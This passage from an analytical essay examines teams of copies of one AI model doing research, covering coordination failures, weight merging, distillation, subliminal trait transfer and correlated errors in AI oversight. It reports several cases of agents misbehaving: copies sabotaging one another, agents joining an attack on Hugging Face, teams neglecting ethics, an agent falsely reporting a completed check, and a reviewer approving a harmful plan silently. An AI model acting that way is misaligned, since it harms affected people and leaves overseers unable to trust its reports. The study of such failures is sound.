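Three comparisons would separate the four explanations. In each, a laboratory would run several teams with different vague directions and several with none. The first would repeat the April experiment. The second would use the August setup on jailbreaks, and the third would do the same without the survey or internet access. If only one explanation is correct, the results should look like this:

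| Main cause of the disagreement | April experiment, repeated | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks without survey or internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in April | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| A good method was already known | Benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| The common literature review | Benefit | No benefit | Benefit |
| Specific ideas instead of vague directions | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit |

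The second comparison is the cheapest to run first because the seven unguided jailbreak teams already exist. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running Claude at about $4 per copy-hour, so seven new teams of five copies, each working for 48 hours, would cost about $6,700 plus the chips for training. Repeating the April experiment with seven teams of each kind would cost about $250,000 at the original price, though shorter runs might be enough.

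A weakness of the third comparison is that removing the survey doesn't remove what the model learned from the same literature in training. If directions still didn't help, the cause could be either a good known method or a preference the copies learned in training.

None of the three would show whether lasting diversity is worth having, because the copies could abandon their directions again. To test that, a laboratory would have to keep the copies on different approaches. The August setup can already do this, since its automated check blocked every method outside the permitted types in the restricted sycophancy runs. The same check could hold each copy to its own approach family for the first half of a run and then let all five choose freely. If those teams still finished no higher than unguided ones over several runs, the unguided teams' narrowness would have done little to lower their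 scores on that problem.

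## Teams built from one model that fail to coordinate

In the April and August experiments, each copy could finish its own work whatever the others did. A copy that ignored a colleague's post might waste time, but it didn't spoil the colleague's experiment. In larger projects, several workers change the same software or rely on one another's results, so one worker's mistake can spoil another's work. In tests of such work, teams of copies often do worse than one copy working alone, although Patel expects copies to do it with almost no miscommunication.

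### The same weights in different situations

Copies have the same weights, but each one's context holds only its own task, the files it has opened and the messages it has received. Copies working on different tasks can't see each other's contexts, and sometimes a copy doesn't know that others are working. This can happen when programmers each give a task to their own agent, the setting that *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies.

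Shared weights help a copy predict what another copy will do, because it can work out what it would do itself. But the prediction is reliable only if it accounts for what the other copy has read. A copy whose context shows that a function is about to change may assume that the other copy has this information too, when the other has seen only the old version.

One test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes close to isolating this cost. Groups of four agents running on the same model chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option. For example, all four might know the same three points in favour of candidate A, while each also knows a different point in favour of candidate B. Each agent then sees A ahead by three to one, although together they know four points for B and only three for A.

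A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. When the facts were divided among four agents that could discuss them, groups running on most models chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of cases. Both conditions used the same weights, so dividing the information caused the drop in accuracy. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 reached about 85%, so a better model can recover much of the lost accuracy.

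### Two correct changes that fail together

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a simple example from programming. Two copies start from the same program, which looks up prices in a database.

1. The first copy makes lookups faster by keeping each price in a temporary store, called a cache, after someone asks for it. It also changes the existing update function to delete the stored price whenever the real one changes.
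2. The second copy adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Its version of the program has no cache, so this is correct.
3. Each version passes its tests. The two copies edited different lines, so the software that merges their work finds no conflict.
4. A customer looks up a price of 100, which goes into the cache. The new function then lowers the price to 80 in the database, but the next customer still sees 100.

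The first copy introduced a rule that every price update must clear the cache, and the second copy couldn't have known about it, even if it had been a better programmer.

In research, this kind of mistake could be harder to notice. Suppose one copy moves 1,000 examples from the training set to the test set to make scores more precise, while another trains a model on the old training set. Nothing crashes, but the model's score is too high because it was trained on some of the test examples.

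Xia and colleagues measured how often such failures happen in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. They built 36 tasks in which an agent had to use an existing function while a script changed how that function worked. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the merged code failed in 97% of 108 runs. An accurate message about the script's change prevented the failure in 82% of runs.

However, those tasks were designed to cause trouble. When agents worked on 417 pairs of real changes from Django's history, only one of 834 runs failed in this way. People had already reviewed those changes and may have made them compatible, so this figure is probably too low for copies working in parallel. The true rate could be anywhere between this figure and the rate on the designed tasks.

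### One agent against two

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) measures how much worse agents perform in pairs than alone. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source software libraries, and each involves adding two small features to the same program. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features, while in the paired condition, two agents build one each in separate workspaces. The paired agents can message each other at any time but can't see each other's files or instructions. Software then merges their work and runs the tests for both features.

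The two features are always compatible, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions conflict when merged directly. The agents therefore have to agree on how to fit their changes together. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model.

| Model | Tasks completed by one agent | Tasks completed by a pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
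| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 | 30 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues estimated an average loss of 41% after adjusting for task difficulty. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. An agent usually completes the easiest tasks even when working with a partner, and usually fails the hardest ones even when working alone.

Dividing the work doesn't fully explain the loss. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while pairs of agents solved three out of ten. Even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs using the best models failed about half the time.

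Larger teams did worse still. In a small test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop may be because larger teams had more features to get right. If each agent is responsible for one feature and succeeds independently of the others, a rate of 68.6% for two agents implies 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

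### Why the pairs failed

Letting paired agents message each other didn't make them more successful. GPT-5 pairs completed 27.9% of tasks whether or not they could send messages, and none of the other models showed a significant difference. Agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on communication. The messages did reduce merge conflicts, because agents told each other which lines they would edit, but the agents said much less about what the code should do.

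In one case, two agents each had to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups. The first agent's option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as different and was supposed to be off by default. The second agent's option reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, nearly all about files and line numbers. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent added both options and reported that the first was on by default. The first agent had stated the correct default earlier, but neither noticed the contradiction.

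Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and found three main causes:

- **Wrong expectations of the partner (42%).** An agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code.
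- **Poor communication (26%).** For example, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

With only 50 runs, each share is uncertain by more than ten percentage points, so the order could easily change. But wrong expectations are clearly common, even though each agent's partner was a copy of itself. Khatua and colleagues suspect training is partly responsible, because models learn to be wary of claims they can't check, and an agent can't check what its partner has done in a separate workspace.

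### Fourteen kinds of failure

A broader study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), examined seven popular multi-agent systems. Experts read the records of many runs and grouped the problems they found into 14 kinds of failure. They refined the definitions until different people applied them consistently, reaching a final agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then used the definitions to label 1,642 records. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77, so the counts are reasonably reliable but not exact.

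| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

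A single agent can also fail in many of these ways, such as by repeating steps or not checking its work. Ignoring another agent's input accounted for only 1.9% of failures, and withholding information for less than 1%.

This seems to conflict with CooperBench, where failures between partners were the main problem. The results probably differ because agents in the two studies had different access to one another's work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the earlier taxonomy came from systems whose agents shared a workspace and a central coordinator. It adds failures that arise only when agents have private information or work for different people, such as never finding out that another agent has a useful ability.

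Cemri and colleagues studied runs that used models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7. Nobody seems to have repeated the count with 2026 models, and some of the most common failures, such as repeating steps, may now be much rarer.

### Failures of the harness and failures of the model

The program around a model, called a harness, determines what each copy can see and do. To find out whether a failure comes from the harness or the model, researchers can change one and keep the other the same.

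Changing only the harness often helps. Cemri and colleagues improved ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by AI agents, without changing its model. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an extra check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6. Xia and colleagues' message about the other agent's change was also a harness fix, but a script wrote it, and it described a finished change. Real copies would have to describe work still in progress.

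Other harnesses try to prevent conflicts before agents write code. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. Its planner gives agents separate parts of the code and decides the order in which to merge their work. *Claim Plane* (2026) decides whether each change can safely go ahead alongside the others before an agent makes it. These methods can prevent mistakes by making agents wait. In the price example, the second copy could have waited for the first to finish, but if each job takes an hour, the pair would then need two hours instead of one.

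Better rules can also help a group divide up work by itself. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act and earn more if they help complete a task. Agents built on one model, Llama 3.1, solved 15.9% of a set of math problems at first and 57% after the group had adapted on practice problems. A single agent solved 51.9%. Most of the group's improvement therefore only brought it level with one agent, and the two may not have had the same computing power.

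Other failures disappear when a better model runs in the same harness. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents build a computer game. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the code but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working on the same files. Assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference, and the finished games were all poor.

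Newer models also handled disagreement better. When Anthropic gave three copies of one model incompatible instructions for the same program, the copies assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with the oldest models, the conflict either ended by force or didn't end.

The human pairs in CooperBench succeeded without a better harness, which is further evidence that some failures come from the model. A harness can supply missing information, but the model still has to use it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the CooperBench researchers recommend both training that rewards coordination and regular checks on how well the agents' code fits together.

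### When copies make the same choice at the same time

Some coordination problems arise because the copies are too similar. Suppose there are two files, and two copies must choose different ones at the same moment without talking. If each has a 90% chance of picking the first file, they pick the same file 82% of the time. If each tossed a coin, they would pick the same file half the time.

When 30 agents started a project simultaneously, Anthropic saw 18 of them give their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They all tried to get ahead by submitting requests constantly. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

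A harness can prevent many such collisions. In the simplest case, it only has to give each copy a number and tell it to work on the file with that number. A queue would prevent collisions in the job system. Preventing collisions this way is much easier than fixing wrong expectations, because the copies only need some difference between them that they can all act on.

### Teams of copies that coordinate well

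Copies do best when they can share findings without depending on one another's unfinished work. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had a shared forum and were told to review one another's findings. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Agents working independently found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens.

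The team found about ten flaws per million tokens and the independent agents found about three, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the independent agents had to search assigned parts of the code, and about half of the team's flaws were outside those parts. Counting only the assigned parts, the team found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The team's main advantage may therefore have been its freedom to choose where to look. Its agents also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. The team and the independent agents found only 12 of the same flaws.

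The forum probably helped the August alignment teams for similar reasons, although that comparison was based on single runs. Copies can also organize themselves without permission. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported this after hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### More effective but less aligned

A team can also coordinate well enough to finish a job but fail to do it ethically. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For ten tasks, the team was a simulated consultancy whose agents had different roles and emailed one another, and for the other two it was a software team. Each task had a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one. On average, the teams did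 better than the single agents on the business goal but worse on the ethical one.

In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed programmes to improve people's finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans with automatic refinancing. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. For the consultancy, ethics meant how well a proposal followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. A language model assigned the scores, but human raters also judged the teams' proposals to be less ethical.

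The emails show that agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider who might be harmed. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and later stopped including them. As in the test with job candidates, somebody in the group had the decisive information, but it didn't affect the result.

The tasks rewarded unethical choices, so a team that forgets an ethical constraint will score higher on business for that reason alone. When Shen and colleagues repeated the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics deficit shrank from 0.48 to 0.05, and their business advantage shrank from 0.55 to 0.06. Much of the teams' extra effectiveness therefore seems to have come from neglecting ethics.

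One software task was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The teams tried a wider variety of methods than single agents, which mostly used the simplest way of prompting a model. This counts in teams' favour on diversity, but their wider search also found the cheapest policies, which missed the most cases of sepsis.

The gap depends on the model and the task. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the sepsis task too, but on a news recommendation task, teams still recommended more misinformation than single agents. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members, so a laboratory has to test the team as well as the model.

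Shen and colleagues found that adding simple forms of review did not close the gap. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

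## Pooling what separate copies have learned

A forum works well for sharing finished findings, such as a security flaw or a test score. But a copy that spends weeks on a problem also learns things that are harder to post, such as which experiments tend to be worth running. Patel's company, in which every copy soon knows what the others have learned, needs a way to share both. Copies can write notes for one another. A laboratory can also train copies separately and merge their weights, or train one model on what all of them produced.

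### Notes, code and skills

The simplest shared memory is a folder of files. In *CORAL* (2026), each agent has its own workspace but can read and add to a common store of attempts, notes and skills (reusable procedures and scripts). *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) stores the whole record of what an agent did, including details that a summary would leave out.

Xie (2026), in *Forage V2*, measured how much such notes help. In the system, an evaluator agent works out how much there is to find, and a planner agent collects it. Neither can see the other's code. After each run, both write short lessons from their own part of it, such as that a certain website blocks automated access. The system saves each lesson as a separate file and never overwrites an old one. The next run's agents get an index of the lessons and can follow or ignore them.

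In the main test, agents had to collect the specifications of every NVIDIA desktop graphics card from 1990 to 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 did six runs and accumulated 54 lessons. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did six runs with these lessons and six without.

| | Opus | Sonnet without notes | Sonnet with Opus's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 99.7% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| Average cost | $5.05 | $9.40 | $5.13 |
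| Average number of rounds | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Evaluators' estimates of how many products exist | 265–303 | 320–411 | 266–359 |

The savings in cost and rounds are large. Coverage is harder to interpret because it is a share of the total number of products estimated by each run's own evaluator, and nobody knows the true total. Three of the Sonnet runs with notes estimated exactly 266 products, which Xie considers the strongest evidence that knowledge transferred. But one of those evaluators justified its estimate by citing matching figures from earlier runs in the notes, so the three estimates were not independent, and a wrong number could have spread the same way.

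Xie recognizes that notes can make agents stop too early. If the notes suggest that about 270 products exist, an evaluator may accept this without checking. The system has three guards against it:

- From the second round on, a checklist asks the evaluator whether its estimate is still accurate and whether it is being too lenient.
- The evaluator keeps its reasoning from earlier rounds, so it can see whether its estimate is still changing.
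- The planner can use up to eight rounds, which gives it time to find products that contradict the estimate.

Sonnet had these guards both with and without the notes, so the comparison doesn't show how much they helped.

Opus's six runs are the closer comparison for a team of copies, because the same model wrote and read the notes. The gains were small. Every run took four rounds, and coverage was already 100% in the first run, but the cost fell from about $5.70 in the first two runs to $4.40 in the last two. The task may have been too easy for Opus to improve much. Still, a copy can learn only what an equally able copy happened to find, whereas Sonnet had notes from a stronger model.

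A copy also records only what it recognizes as a lesson and can put into words, and the others must use part of their context to read it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that sharing everything overwhelms agents. *MemCo* (2026) notes that a lesson from one environment may be of little use in another, and *CORAL* notes that agents may forget to consult the shared memory. Putting the files in each copy's workspace, which worked best in the April study, might help copies remember to consult them.

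Pooling spreads bad lessons as easily as good ones. In an early trial of *Forage V2*, an agent found and read the other agent's hidden script. The system then saved what the agent had learned from it as an ordinary lesson for later runs. People can read and delete a written note, but this is much harder with a lesson stored in a model's weights.

### Averaging the weights

Merging starts with further training. The laboratory trains several copies of one model on different work, so each ends up with slightly different weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls the difference a task vector:

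τ = θ_trained − θ_start

Here θ stands for the whole list of weights. To merge n copies, the laboratory averages their task vectors and adds the result to the starting weights. This is the same as averaging the trained weights directly.

Averaging weights would usually fail for two models trained from different starting points, even if they had learned the same things. Suppose each model has one internal unit that detects questions and another that detects code, but the units are in opposite order in the two models. Averaging the weights then produces two units that each respond half to questions and half to code, so neither reliably detects either one. Copies with a common starting point begin with their units in the same order, and moderate further training rarely changes that order. *MergeSE* (2026), a tool for merging programming models, therefore rejects pairs that come from different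 base models.

Averaging works because of a property called linear mode connectivity, which means that the models on the straight line between two trained models also perform well. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that this property typically arises because the two models share much of their training.

Averaging can still lose what the copies learned. The table shows, with invented numbers, how training changed three weights in each of three copies.

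| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in copy A | +0.8 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Change in copy B | −0.7 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Change in copy C | −0.1 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Plain average | 0 | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| TIES | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

The copies' changes to weight 1 cancel exactly. If the weight started at 2.0, the copies now have 2.8, 1.3 and 1.9, which average to 2.0. Only copy C changed weight 2 much, and averaging cuts that change to about a third. Averaging preserves a change in full only where the copies agree, as on weight 3.

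The last row uses a method called TIES. Yadav, Tam and Choshen, in *Resolving Interference When Merging Models*, compare merging to a vote on each weight, in which models can disagree or abstain. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes the procedure in three steps:

1. In each copy, set the smallest changes to zero. In the example, every copy keeps its two largest changes.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
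3. Average only the changes that have the same sign as the total.

On weight 1, the remaining changes are +0.8 from copy A and −0.7 from copy B. They sum to +0.1, so TIES keeps copy A's change in full and discards copy B's. This rule selects the larger change, which is not necessarily the more useful one, so the merged model could lose something valuable that copy B had learned.

### How many copies, trained how far apart

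The gains from merging flatten after about five or six models. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) merged up to nine specialist models in fields such as algebra, biology and code. They made 10,866 merged models from base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. On average, the gap between the merged model's prediction error and its lower limit shrank roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of specialists. If this held exactly, merging two would bring half of the possible improvement over using one, merging five 80%, and merging nine 89%. Larger models were easier to merge.

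Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, found a similar limit with two other merging methods. Merging four models instead of two raised scores on a math test by four to six points, but merging ten instead of four changed scores on six tests by at most 1.3 points. They attribute the limit to correlation between the models' changes, which works like the correlation between errors in the formula for independent opinions. Copies that have worked on the same problem and learned similar things should therefore reach the limit sooner than specialists in different fields.

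The other limit is how far apart training has moved the models. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) studied 22 merges. Fifteen stayed within one percentage point of the base model's average score or beat it, and the other seven scored far below it. One of the seven, a merge of a math specialist and a code specialist, averaged 49.5% on six tests, compared with 68.0% for the base model.

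Lee and colleagues predict such collapses from the variance of the copies' changes, which in the three-copy example is 0.38 for weight 1 and less than 0.01 for weight 3. A score based on this variance identified five of the seven collapses in advance, with no false alarms. The number of conflicting signs did not predict collapse. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) also found that measures of conflict between weight changes were poor predictors, so TIES may address only part of the problem. TIES raised the math and code merge to 61.1%, still well below the base.

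How long copies can safely train before merging depends on the training setup. Lee and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on medical abstracts. The variance score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, so four times as much text doubled it. The copies still merged safely after a billion tokens each, and by extrapolation would have reached the danger threshold at about 7.5 billion. But when Lee and colleagues raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) fivefold, the pair went far past the threshold in less than another billion tokens, and the merged model scored 20 points below the base model.

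A merge can avoid a collapse and still fail. By default, Lee and colleagues average the models' changes and then divide by the number of models again, so each model in a merge of eight contributes only 1/64 of its change. That merge scored 68.0%, compared with 68.1% for the base model, so it did no harm but brought no benefit. Their method for repairing bad merges has a similar weakness. It brought the math and code merge back to 67.8%, but the repaired model solved only 30% of a set of hard math problems, compared with 54% for the math specialist.

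Even before a collapse, longer training can make merged models worse. In Horoi and colleagues' tests with image classifiers, training for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised the separate models' accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0% but lowered the accuracy of most merged models by up to three points. In the later steps, the models mostly memorized a few difficult examples, and merging erased most of what they had memorized. This is a bad sign for research, where the valuable result may be something unusual that only one copy has learned.

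Plain averaging was the only method in those tests that didn't suffer from longer training. But Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found the reverse with language models. When they trained five specialists for five times as long as was best for each one alone, plain averaging lost 14 to 23 points, while TIES did best with some overtraining. They trained small add-on sets of weights instead of the whole model, which may explain part of the difference. A laboratory would have to test merging on its own models.

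Automated researchers would probably learn from their work by reinforcement learning, and there is little evidence on how well models trained this way can be merged. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) argues that standard merging methods are not well suited to them. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between merging two such models, each trained on one task, and training a single model on both tasks. But the trained models each solved only 12 to 16% of the test tasks, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

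### Training one model on all the copies' work

Instead of combining the copies' weights, a laboratory can use the copies as teachers for a new student model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the obvious method, training the student on transcripts of the copies' work, falls short. The student learns what to do in situations that its teachers reached, but its own mistakes lead it into situations that the transcripts don't cover.

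Several developers therefore use on-policy distillation, in which the student does the work and the teachers correct it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a version with seven specialists:

1. The student attempts a task and writes an answer.
2. The system sends the answer to the specialist in that subject, which computes how likely it would have been to write each token.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist rates it higher than the student did, and less likely if the specialist rates it lower.

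If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist assigns it 0.6, the correction is ln(0.6/0.2), or about +1.1. If the specialist assigns it 0.05, the correction is about −1.4. The student gets this feedback on every token, while an ordinary test would only show whether the whole answer was right.

The method can combine more models than averaging seems to handle well. Solar Open 2 used twelve specialists, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten. But it needs far more computing resources. Lee and colleagues' check before a merge takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas Solar Open 2's specialists were too large to fit on the chips together, so the system had to swap them in and out.

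A common starting point also helps with distillation. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) trains its teachers from one base model partly to reduce their mismatch with the student. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures how often teacher and student favour the same next tokens, and notes that a student has more trouble using a teacher's feedback when this overlap is low. Copies that have diverged widely are therefore harder to pool by distillation.

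In these systems, each task has a label, such as math or code, that determines which specialist to consult. Nine copies working on the same research problem have no such labels, so when the copies disagree, someone must decide whose judgment the student should learn. Motif 3's developers also switched off automatic grading at this stage, so the student learned to match its teachers whether or not they were right.

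### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn things that nobody meant to teach it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, they told a model it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained another model on these numbers, which contained no reference to cats. When they asked the trained model for its favourite animal, it sometimes said the cat.

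Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on a common starting point, and a very simple model shows why. Suppose a model's output is its weights multiplied by an input x. The student has the starting weights w, and the teacher has w + d, where d is the change that gave it the trait. One training step on the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

η (d · x) x

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this moves the student towards the trait, multiply the step by d. The result is η(d · x)², which is never negative. Whatever x is about, the step either moves the student towards the trait or has no effect on it. If the student had started from different weights, the step would also depend on that difference and could point either way. Real language models are far more complicated, but the theory gives a similar result for them under certain conditions.

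Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models to test how much the starting point matters. They compared students that learned from a biased teacher's numbers with control students that learned from an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did. Among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the median increase to 0.8 points. The effect therefore does not require a common starting point, but it is much stronger with one, and copies of one model have an identical starting point.

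Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, the method developers use to pool specialists, and it passed on preferences more consistently and with less training. The effect is difficult to filter out. Removing animal names from the training signal greatly reduced it but did not eliminate it. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student can pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own.

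One copy in a team of AI researchers could learn a bad habit, such as exaggerating its results, and pass it on through transcripts that look clean. Tang and colleagues studied harmless preferences in models far smaller than any automated researcher, so the size of this risk is unknown. Checking only the content of the transcripts would not rule it out, so a laboratory would also have to test the copies before using them as teachers and test the student after training.

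Merging weights can also spread faults, and how much depends on the method. If the change to weight 2 in the three-copy example were a fault in copy C, averaging would reduce it to about a third, while TIES would pass it on in full. The same applies to good behaviour that only one copy has learned. One of Kozodoi and colleagues' five specialists had learned to refuse harmful requests. In their largest model, plain averaging produced merges that refused at most about a quarter of such requests, while the best TIES merge refused 68.5%.

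### How often to pool

Frequent pooling spreads discoveries quickly. If copies pool every ten days, a discovery takes five days on average to reach the others, and if they pool daily, it takes half a day. Frequent pooling also makes merging safer, because the copies have less time to drift apart. If differences grow as they did in Lee and colleagues' test, copies that pool a quarter as often drift twice as far. Kozodoi and colleagues mention ATM, a method that alternates training with merging.

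But every merge also makes the copies identical again, erasing the different habits they had developed since the last one, except for what survives in the merged model. Like the members of March's organization, copies that learn from one another too quickly may give up good ideas before any of them has developed those ideas.

The argument for pooling rarely is that progress depends on selection, and selection needs variety. On this view, intelligence improves mainly because an outside process, such as natural selection or a market, keeps what works and drops the rest. Suppose the scores of nine copies' methods have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best will be about 7.4 points above average. If frequent pooling cuts the standard deviation to 1 point, the best will be only about 1.5 points above average, so selection gains much less.

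One reply is that a sufficiently capable mind can do this internally, by thinking of nine different approaches, testing them all and keeping the best, without needing nine separate histories. It would also learn more from each test because it would remember all the others. Another reply is that natural selection gave each human one continuous memory because remembering is so useful for long tasks. Unified memory can therefore coexist with selection, but selection among humans still works on many separate individuals. The human case thus supports pooling within one team more than pooling everything into a single mind.

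Whether the first reply holds depends on the model. The April copies without directions were free to spread out but crowded into a few families, so at least that model did not reliably produce variety on its own. A more capable model might, but it could deliberately vary only the choices it notices. Copies with separate histories may also come to differ in assumptions that none of them has thought to question.

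A laboratory can pool notes and weights at different rates. It could share notes daily, so that no copy repeats a failed experiment, and merge weights only every few months. It can also save every copy's weights before a merge and restart any of them later, which neither natural selection nor a human organization can do. Storage is cheap, but the laboratory would still need a way to notice that one of the merged copies had been pursuing a better approach.

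## When one model family does alignment research and checks it

Copies that share what they have learned also share their mistakes, so their work needs checking, and another copy is the cheapest reviewer. Checking matters most in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. If reviewers miss a serious mistake, a laboratory could release a dangerous model believing it is safe.

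### Why shared errors hurt checking more than searching

Suppose that three reviewers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same flaw 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that half the time they share one outcome, so that they all catch the flaw or all miss it, and otherwise judge independently. The correlation between any two reviewers is then 0.5, and the chance that all three miss a flaw is

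0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0505

or about 5%. Out of 1,000 flaws, about 50 get through instead of one. Adding reviewers hardly helps, because a hundred of them would still miss 5%.

The same overlap does less damage to a search. If three copies each have a 10% chance of finding a good method, at least one succeeds 27% of the time when they are independent and 19% of the time when they share outcomes in this way. This cuts the chance of success by about 30%, but when the search fails, the laboratory knows it has no good method yet and can keep looking. When every reviewer misses a flaw, however, the laboratory sees only unanimous approval. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on the risks of using many similar AI agents, warns that such a failure can look just like genuine agreement.

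If a copy also wrote the work, it has already fixed the flaws it noticed. In the same example, a second copy misses 10% of all flaws but 55% of those the first copy missed.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The correlation of 0.5 is invented. Most measurements compare different models, and copies of one model probably overlap more.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because accurate models often agree simply by being right. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the one with 349 models, where most questions have ten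 options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Pairs of models agreed more often if they had the same developer, a common base architecture or similar sizes, and if both were more accurate. On the smaller leaderboard, a shared developer added only 2 percentage points. In the same regression, two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average are predicted to agree on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, 14 points more than two average models. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added 7 points and the same increase in accuracy added 5. A laboratory that wants a second opinion from a strong model may therefore get less independence than it expects by choosing a different developer.

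Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option attracts every model. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also agree on an answer that counts as an error. These figures also don't show how often two models are wrong together, which is what matters when one model checks another.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that compares models' agreement with what their accuracy alone would produce. For simple right-or-wrong judgments, it is

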